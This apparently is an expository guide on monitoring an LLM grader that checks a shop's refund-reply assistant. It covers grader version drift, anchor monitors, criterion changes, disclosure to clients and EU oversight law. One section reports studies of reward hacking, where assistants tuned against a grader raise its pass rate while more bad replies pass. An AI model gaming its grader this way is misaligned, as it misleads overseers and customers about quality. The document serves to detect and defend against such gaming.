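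Suppose the shop switches to a newer grader that is better at spotting bad replies. Its sensitivity is still 0.95, but its specificity rises from 0.70 to 0.85. The assistant hasn't changed, and 80% of its replies are good.

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies passed per day | 600 | 300 |
| Raw pass rate | 82% | 79% |
| Corrected with the old grader's error rates | 80% | 75% |
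| Corrected with each grader's own error rates | 80% | 80% |

The better grader the shop bought has pushed the raw rate below the 80% minimum, so the head of support would withdraw the assistant. The old correction makes this false fall larger, because it counts every extra fail as evidence of more bad replies.

Actual version changes can shift verdicts much more. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had language models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share that Claude Opus rated as worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between versions 4.6 and 5.5. An earlier and a later Gemini model differed by 53 points on 60 papers. In a smaller sample that all five Opus versions reviewed, the shares were 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12%, in order of release, while human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews.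 Rerunning either the first or the last version changed its verdict on only one paper. Telling the models that about 30% of papers are accepted widened the gap between those two versions.

On 57 papers, the two versions' estimates of where each paper ranked had a correlation of 0.73, but the shares of papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. A team that only wants a ranking may therefore be able to switch to a new version, but a team that uses a fixed cut-off has to set it again.

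A new model version can be a stricter or more lenient grader than the last, so teams cannot assume the direction in advance. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that Qwen 3.6 graded research proposals more leniently than Qwen 3.5. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that all five version changes it examined in essay grading altered the graders' strictness, and the direction varied even within one model family. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that a newer or larger grader often brought no reliable gain.

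Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, which need different remedies.

| What changes | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strictness | Scores move, but outputs stay in much the same order | Adjust the cut-off using labelled outputs |
| The order of outputs | Outputs trade places more often than when the same grader runs twice | Grade the old outputs again, or keep the old grader |
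| The ability to tell outputs apart | Most outputs get the same score | Don't use the new grader |

Mistral Small 3.2 is an example of the last kind. It gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, which its predecessor had not done. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations would not have noticed the problem. The same model could still tell good from bad on code reviews, so passing a test on one kind of material doesn't show that a grader works on another.

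Gemma 4 ranked proposals in a different order from Gemma 3. It was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, and no single adjustment to the scores can undo that. Even when the main change is in strictness, adjusting the scores may correct only part of the difference. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 and put 33% of proposals on the other side of the cut-off. Recalibration reduced that to 19%.

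### Running both graders before the switch

The remedy is to run the old and new graders on the same labelled replies while the old one is still in use. On the shop's 200 replies, the new grader would fail 34 of the 40 bad ones, compared with 28 for the old one. Whether those six extra catches are convincing depends on which verdicts changed. If the new grader catches six bad replies that the old one missed and misses none that the old one caught, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it catches eight and misses two, the probability rises to 11%, and the shop should label more replies before relying on the improvement.

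The shop should also run both graders on one full day of replies. The extra grading would cost about $40 and need no labels. The two graders give 82% and 79% for the same replies, so the three-point difference must come from the grader.

The head of support can then adjust her settings. Her old minimum pass rate of 80% corresponded to 76.9% good replies, which corresponds to a raw pass rate of 76.5% with the new grader. Escalation grows from 1,800 replies a day to 2,100, which adds ten hours of reading a day at two minutes per reply. Any chart of the pass rate should show a break in the line at the date of the switch.

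This work will be needed often. Guo counts five Opus versions between February and September 2026, so a team that reviews its settings every three months could face a new version at most of its reviews.

### Changes that nobody announces

A provider can change a model without changing its name, and a colleague can edit the grader's prompt without telling anyone. When the pass rate then moves, staff have to work out whether the assistant got worse or the grader changed.

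Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the current grader re-judge a fixed set of human-labeled outputs, called anchors, at regular intervals. Because the anchors don't change, only a change in the grader can shift the result.

Li tested this on public datasets of human-rated chatbot answers and summaries. To imitate an unannounced update, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one regraded for every 20 new items, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. With 200 anchors and one regraded for every five new items, it detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 runs on summaries.

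Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong conclusion. When Li simulated a much harsher grader, the smaller set revealed the change so slowly that the monitor attributed it to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers, although only the grader had changed.

Checking too often causes the opposite problem, false alarms. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot runs in which nothing changed. Even a weekly test at that level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Li uses a statistical method designed for constant checking, but a team that checks once a week can instead set a stricter significance level.

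If a plain rerun changes about 4 of the shop's 200 verdicts, chance would produce ten or more changes less than once in two years of weekly checks, so ten is a reasonable alarm threshold. The shop has to measure how many verdicts a plain rerun normally changes before it sets the threshold. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that when a grader compared two models of similar quality, 21.2% of individual outcomes changed on a rerun, though the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

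An alarm at ten would have only a slightly better than even chance of catching the improved grader in a given week, because only six of the 40 bad replies get a different verdict. Adding 60 bad replies that the grader is known to have passed would help a lot, since about 30 of them would now fail. Staff should use these extra replies only to detect changes, not to estimate specificity.

### When the outputs change

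The grader's error rates can change even if the grader and the assistant stay the same. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 bad replies concern orders between day 31 and day 60, and the grader passes half of those but only a sixth of the other 1,200. It then wrongly passes 600 replies, for a specificity of 0.70.

After Christmas, more customers write late, and the difficult group grows to 1,400 of the 2,000 bad replies. The grader now passes 700 of those and 100 of the other 600, so its specificity is 0.60. The raw pass rate rises from 82% to 84%, and the old correction gives an estimate of 83% good replies instead of 80%. The assistant still writes 2,000 bad replies, but 200 more of them reach customers.

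Separate error rates for the two groups would fix this, but the shop's 200 labels contain only about 16 bad replies from the difficult group. Monitoring the groups separately is still worthwhile. In Li's tests, a monitor that tracked each topic detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, while a monitor that pooled all topics never did.

A new assistant can have the same effect even when customers' questions stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that a different model writes in a different style or at a different length, which changes how the grader's biases affect its scores. It recommends testing, for every new model, whether the corrected machine scores still match human labels on average. If they don't, the team should recalibrate or stop claiming a particular level of quality. Fiedler's biology comparison was an example of this.

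Only fresh random labels can reveal a change in specificity. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from *a* to *b* with a test at the 5% level, the old and new samples must each contain about

7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

bad replies. For the shop, one reply in five is bad, so the number of labels is five times as high.

| Fall in specificity | Bad replies in each sample | Random labels in each sample |
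|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.40 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.70 to 0.55 | 160 | 800 |
| 0.70 to 0.60 | 353 | 1,765 |

The shop's sample of 200 is therefore large enough to detect a collapse but not a moderate decline. Labelling more replies later doesn't fully solve this, because the first sample has only 40 bad replies. Even with an unlimited second sample, the shop would have little better than an even chance of noticing a fall to 0.55.

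Reading a sample of passed outputs gives an early warning for less work. If agents check 60 random passes a day, they read 420 a week in 14 hours and find about 31 that should have failed. Once a few weeks have confirmed that this count is normal, a weekly count of 44 or more should raise an alarm, since chance alone would produce one that high in about one week in a hundred. If specificity fell to 0.55, the alarm would go off in slightly more than half of weeks, and within two weeks about four times in five.

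The alarm doesn't identify the cause. If the anchors' verdicts have changed too, the grader is the most likely cause. If they haven't, the replies have probably changed, and the shop needs a new random sample of 200 labeled replies to estimate the error rates again.

### When the criterion changes

People change criteria as they read outputs, as Shankar and colleagues observed, so a revision is often an improvement. However, pass rates from before and after a revision aren't directly comparable. Suppose the manager decides that a reply offering store credit must also give the day-60 deadline. Her staff recheck the 200 labelled replies and find that 14 of the 160 good ones leave it out. The new wording reduces the number of good replies to 146, and the pass rate falls from 80% to 73%.

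Replies labelled under both wordings form a bridge sample. In this sample, the new wording lowers the share of good replies by seven points, from 80% to 73%. If 76% of replies are good under the new wording a month later, the assistant has probably improved by three points. Without the bridge sample, the shop would see a four-point fall from 80%. The seven-point difference has a margin of error of 3.5 points, because each reply is compared with itself. With a separate sample of 200 replies for each wording, the margin would be about 8.3 points.

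The relabelling is quick when a revision only adds a requirement. Bad replies stay bad, so staff need to reread only the good ones, though they should also check a few bad ones in case their own standards have shifted. The grader then has to judge all 200 replies under the new rubric, because it may apply the added requirement less reliably than the old ones.

A bridge doesn't work when the refund policy itself changes. If the full-refund period grew to 45 days, last month's replies would be wrong by the new rules, but the assistant wrote them under the old ones. Relabelling them can test whether the grader applies the new policy, but measuring how well the assistant does requires new replies, so the shop has to start a new series.

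The grader's prompt needs a version number even when the criteria stay the same. Li gave the same model a stricter prompt that told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and "when torn, choose the lower". The average overall score for the same summaries fell by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. *PromptOps* (2026) treats prompts and labelled cases as linked, because new cases lead to prompt changes and a new prompt exposes further failures. The simplest record stores the versions of the criterion, the grader's model and prompt, and the assistant with every verdict. Every human label should include the version of the criterion that the labeller used.

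### When developers tune the assistant to pass

Developers who see a pass rate every morning will try to raise it. They might train the assistant with the grader's verdicts as a reward, or try 20 prompts and keep the one that passes most often. Either method favours replies that the grader passes, including bad ones that it passes by mistake.

Suppose that after a month of this, 80% of replies are still good, but the bad ones have become more plausible and specificity has fallen to 0.30. The raw pass rate has risen from 82% to 90%, and the old correction gives an estimate of 92% good replies, but the number of bad replies that pass has risen from 600 to 1,400 a day.

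Tuning can also bring a real improvement that the pass rate exaggerates. The shop could let the assistant write up to three drafts and send the first that passes. If each draft had the same independent chance of being good, almost 93% of the replies sent would be good, up from 80%, but 99.4% would have passed. Correcting that pass rate with the old error rates would give 107%, which is impossible. This grader fails 5% of good replies, so any raw pass rate well above 95% means the old error rates no longer hold.

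In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using a grader's verdicts on written criteria as the reward. A panel of three stronger models judged the same answers by the same criteria but had no part in the training. The panel agreed with human graders about as well as people agree with one another.

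With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the share of newly met criteria that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores rose together and that share stayed between 15% and 21%. A stronger grader applies a rubric more faithfully, but it does not make up for what the rubric omits. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. The gains were mainly in completeness, and factual correctness and conciseness declined.

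A control experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) suggests that the reward was the cause. Training on a grader's verdicts raised the grader's scores without changing accuracy. When the same training rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the grader's scores barely changed.

Both experiments relied on models or answer keys to measure quality, whereas a 2025 machine translation contest used professional human annotators as well as automatic scores. The organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking might favour systems that produce several translations and use a quality metric to choose among them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) then reported that the system that came first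 in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair did considerably worse than the top systems in the human evaluation. This doesn't prove that tuning to the metric caused the gap, and the system was still the best in the category for entries built under restrictions.

Tuning a model against a grader can produce gains that people notice too. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), human annotators compared answers from the trained and original models without knowing which was which. A majority preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of comparisons and the original's in 8.7%, though the test was small and the annotators weren't experts.

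The shop can find out which case it is in by labelling 200 random replies from the tuned assistant. If people judge 80% of them good, give or take 5.5 points, the corrected figure of 92% can't be right. The people tuning the assistant shouldn't do the labelling, and the developers shouldn't see the individual labels, or they will start tuning to those too.

### A schedule for the shop

Anthropic's guide recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week and running automated tests at each model upgrade. The schedule below adds checks on the grader, and the head of support sets the limits in advance. All the figures are invented for the example.

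| When | Check | Who does it | Machine verdicts stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Grade the 200 anchors again | The engineer who runs the grader | 10 or more verdicts have changed |
| Weekly | Read 420 random passes, mixed with some fails | Support agents, who don't see the verdicts | 44 or more of the passes are wrong |
| New grader model or prompt | Run the old and new graders on the labelled replies and on one full day | The engineer, with the manager's approval | Sensitivity is below 0.90 or specificity below 0.60, in which case the old grader stays |
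| New assistant model or prompt | Label 200 random replies from the new assistant | Two staff who don't develop the assistant | Either rate is below its limit |
| New wording of the criterion | Relabel the bridge sample and grade it again | The manager and two labellers | Either rate is below its limit |
| Quarterly | Label 200 new random replies, which become the next anchors | Two labellers | Either rate is below its limit |
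| Quarterly | Read 100 whole replies without the rubric and review all seven parameters | The manager and the head of support | A serious fault turns up that no criterion covers |

These limits will sometimes lead to the wrong conclusion. With 40 bad replies in a sample, a grader whose true specificity is still 0.70 would score below 0.60 about 6% of the time. A grader whose true specificity has fallen to 0.55 would stay within the limit about a third of the time. When a result falls outside a limit, the shop should stop relying on the verdicts and label another 200 replies before deciding whether to replace the grader.

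The shop can easily stop using the grader for the decision about the whole assistant, because it can rely on 200 human labels instead. Stopping is much harder for individual replies, because reading all 10,000 at two minutes each would take 333 hours a day, which the shop doesn't have. It could return to the last grader version that met the limits, if the provider still offers it, or let the assistant answer only questions about cheap orders until the new labels are ready. The head of support should choose between these options before she needs one, and have the engineer test switching to it once on a quiet day.

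## Reporting the arrangement and answering for it

Suppose a client who might buy the shop's assistant asks how good its replies are. The shop could truthfully answer that 82% passed and that the replies were "evaluated with human oversight". But a grader that passed 82% of replies at random would produce the same figure, and the claim of oversight would still be true if a manager had written the rubric a year ago and nobody had read a reply since.

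Gaps like these are common in published results. *EvalCards* (2025) cites several earlier studies which found that readers often can't trust an evaluation without reconstructing choices the evaluators never wrote down.

### A statement for the client

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED), gives a good starting list of what to disclose. For a machine-graded result, the list includes the grader's model version and prompt, how far people audited the verdicts, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. The table adapts the list to the shop and adds who made the decisions, which replies nobody reads, and what has changed. All the entries are invented.

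| Item | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Outputs graded | All 10,000 replies that the assistant wrote on 14 September, on one criterion. The result doesn't cover tone or whether refunds arrived |
| Criterion | Version 2, full text attached. A reply that only asks for a missing delivery date counts as a pass |
| Who decided | The support manager wrote the criterion, an engineer chose the grader, and the head of support approved both and set the cut-off. All three work for the shop |
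| Grader | Model, dated version, provider and settings, with version 5 of the prompt attached |
| Human labels | 200 of the day's replies, drawn at random. Two staff labelled each one without seeing the verdict and agreed on 190 before discussion. Nobody used these labels to adjust the prompt |
| Grader's record on the labels | Passed 152 of 160 good replies (95%, give or take 3 points) and failed 28 of 40 bad ones (70%, give or take 14) |
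| Result | Raw pass rate 82%. Estimated share of good replies 80%, give or take 4.1 points, using PPI++ |
| Bad replies that passed | About 600, give or take 330 |
| Reading by people | Agents read and correct all 1,800 fails and read 60 random passes. Nobody reads the other 8,140 |
| Release rule | The assistant stays in service if the raw pass rate is at least 80%, which this grader gives when 76.9% of replies are good |
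| Changes since the last report | New assistant prompt on 2 September, before staff drew the sample. Criterion and grader unchanged |

The grader's results on the labeled replies rule out a random grader, which would have passed about 82% of the bad replies instead of 30%. The shop should report the counts as well as "90% agreement", so the client can redo the correction or work out how the grader would perform on a different mix of replies.

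The shop should also say what its margin of error covers. ISED wants almost every evaluation to report a confidence interval, and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%. That interval covers the choice of questions but not marking mistakes, which ISED treats separately. The narrow margin around the shop's raw pass rate also leaves out the grader's mistakes.

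Full disclosure makes the assistant look worse. A competitor with an identical product could advertise "82%, give or take 0.8 points", while the shop reports 80%, a margin five times as wide, and 600 bad replies a day that nobody catches. The client can remove this disadvantage by asking every seller for the same counts. A seller who doesn't have them either never tested the grader against people or didn't keep the results.

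ISED recommends keeping part of a test set private, since developers may train on anything public. It also recommends sharing more with trusted bodies than with the general public, and says that developers may need detailed findings to improve a system. For the shop, keeping test data private conflicts with giving developers detailed findings, because developers who see the labelled replies can tune the assistant to them. The shop can give its developers some of the 1,800 replies that agents correct each day and keep the 200 labelled ones for testing. It should publish neither set, because both contain customers' messages.

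### What official bodies ask for

A July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science goes into more detail about records. It recommends keeping complete logs of the model under test and the grader, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. Evaluators should mark each run as a trial, a development run or a final test, and record which settings they tried and discarded. If a customer complains in November about a reply from September, the shop can find out which grader and which prompt passed it.

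The advice only partly applies to the shop. The Network wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing tests of what models can do, and excluded tests that evaluators build themselves. It also excluded the interpretation of results, so the advice can't help the head of support decide whether 600 bad replies are too many. Neither this document nor ISED's post recommends that evaluators name the person who approved the rubric or the cut-off.

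The American standards institute, NIST, published a draft on the same subject, *NIST AI 800-2*, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices in it as preliminary and voluntary, and addresses them mainly to technical staff. The part on reporting covers statistical uncertainty, the release of evaluation details, and the need to state the limits of claims. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version; the Network's July document still cites the January text as an initial public draft.

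NIST took comments until 31 March and doesn't plan to publish them, so the available comments are those their authors released, which may not be typical.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Its main criticism is that an average hides how a system fails. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails different tasks on each run, because people can take over the tasks it can't do. The researchers therefore want reports to show how results vary across tasks and runs. The shop could add that 400 of its 600 wrong passes concern orders between day 31 and day 60. A client whose customers mostly return things late would learn more from that than from a narrower margin of error on the pass rate.

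They also want evaluators to release transcripts. In a customer-service test called τ-bench, they had a language model check complete records of agents' work against set rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the final scores alone would not have shown. The comment gives no error rate for the checking model, though one is as necessary there as it is for the shop's grader.

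The researchers also ask that claims specify whether a person will check the system's work. They point out that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose user reviews its output, but too low for one that acts alone. At the shop, 94% of the replies customers receive are good after agents correct them, but a client who bought the assistant without hiring the agents would get 80%.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations are more concerned with who decides what to measure. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes a test of whether language models steer home buyers by race. Staff who read the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The letter doesn't report how many they found, so it supports reading some outputs but gives no basis for deciding how many.

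For high-stakes uses such as lending and hiring, the signatories want results for each legally protected group, written procedures for human oversight, and monitoring after release. They also want a plan for replacing the grader model, because its provider can withdraw it at any time. They want lawyers and compliance staff to help set the objectives, because a well-run evaluation can still miss a harm that nobody thought to define.

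The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to recognise that many readers of evaluations have no technical training, since the results are increasingly used in certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. For these readers, "about 600 bad replies a day reach customers" is probably the most useful line in the shop's statement.

### Whether setting parameters is human oversight in law

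The answer depends on what the system does. European Union law treats checking a chatbot's politeness very differently from checking decisions about people. Suppose a lender copies the shop's arrangement. A language model drafts decisions on 10,000 loan applications, and a grader compares each draft with the lending policy. Staff read the drafts that fail, and those that pass go out unread.

| What the grader checks | Article 14 of the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
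|---|---|---|
| Tone of customer-service replies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Refund terms in those replies | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply while the reply only states the terms. It might if the system itself refused refunds |
| Draft decisions on personal loans | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Applies to every decision in which no person has a meaningful part |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or mark students' work, but not a shop's refund assistant. Under the Act, the shop's main duty is to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as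 lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output in any case, and stop it. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

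Article 14 requires people to check every output only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. This suggests that other high-risk systems can operate with less than complete review. But the lender's head of credit can't reverse a decision she never sees, and a cut-off she chose in March doesn't help her notice a malfunction in June. Setting the parameters is therefore probably not enough oversight by itself, though it might be when combined with sampling, alarms and a tested way of stopping the system, depending on the risk. No court has had to rule on this, because the duties don't apply yet. The grader can't count as the overseer, since the Act requires natural persons, but it can be one of their tools.

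The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is stricter about individual decisions and already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Under the European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), oversight counts as human involvement only if it is meaningful and not a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The head of credit has the authority, but she chose the cut-off before the applicant applied, so she can't have considered his data. On this reading, the lender's decisions that nobody read are solely automated, however carefully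 people wrote the criteria. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a similar test, based on whether there was meaningful human involvement "in the taking of the decision".

Having a person approve the verdicts without reviewing them wouldn't help. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A grader's verdict that loan officers almost always follow could count as an automated decision for the same reason.

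Article 22 still allows an organisation to make a decision automatically if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to give their own view, contest the result, and have a human intervene. The lender therefore needs to give people a way to reach a human reviewer that doesn't depend on the grader's verdict.

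It could go further and have a loan officer read every refusal before it goes out. If 3,000 of the 10,000 drafts were refusals and each file took 15 minutes, the reading would take 750 hours, or a full day's work for 94 people. That would use up much of the saving from automation, but 15 minutes with the full file would be hard to dismiss as a token check.

### Who answers for a wrong reply that passed

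One of the 600 replies that the shop's grader wrongly passes goes to a man whose kettle arrived 45 days ago. In it, the assistant promises him a full refund, and nobody at the shop reads it. He posts the kettle back, and an agent tells him he can only have store credit.

The shop itself would have trouble denying responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had made a similar mistake, telling a passenger that a reduced bereavement fare could be claimed after travelling. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning didn't depend on whether an employee had read the chatbot's answer.

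It is harder to say whether anyone at the shop is to blame. One view is that whoever sets the parameters answers for every verdict. The head of support knew from the 200 labels that roughly 600 bad replies would pass each day. She accepted that number to save reading time, and she could have changed it. She knew there would be customers like the kettle's owner, even though she didn't know about that particular case.

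The stricter cut-off would have cost the shop less and caught 400 of the 600 bad replies. If the kettle reply was one of those 400, the head of support chose the worse rule, and the customer has a fair complaint against her. If it was one of the other 200, the only way to stop it was to read every reply that passed, which would have cost far more than the mistakes it prevented. In that case it is hard to see what she did wrong, though she still owes him an explanation of the rule and the shop should still honour the promise.

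"Whoever sets the parameters" also covers more than one person. The engineer may have left the delivery date out of the text the grader receives, or the manager's criterion may not have covered returns already in the post. The log and the "who decided" entry in the shop's statement let people tell these cases apart. Without those records, they may well blame the agent who gave the customer the bad news, although she never saw the reply.

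The opposing view is that nobody can answer for a verdict that nobody read. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued more broadly that it would be unjust to hold the makers and operators of learning machines responsible for what the machines do, because those people can't fully predict or control it. The kettle reply fits this description fairly well, since no one at the shop knew about the promise or intended it. The grader's log may contain an explanation for the pass, but that explanation may not give the real cause.

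This is a poor excuse, though, because it would let the shop reduce its responsibility by reading less. Its agents now read 1,800 failed replies a day. If they stopped, the shop would make more mistakes but, by that reasoning, be responsible for fewer of them. A cannery that tests one tin in a thousand is still responsible for the tins it didn't open. The head of support couldn't predict this verdict, but she had measured how often such verdicts occur, which is enough to make her responsible for the rule.

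The argument is much stronger as a reason not to delegate some decisions at all. The shop can make up for its mistake by paying the kettle's owner. If the lender wrongly refuses a woman a loan, she may lose the house she wanted to buy, and she needs to know why she was refused. The AI Act gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the system's part in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The head of credit can explain the policy, the cut-off and the error rate, but she can't explain this refusal until someone opens the file. The applicant may have lost the house by then, so a loan officer should read the refusal before the lender sends it.
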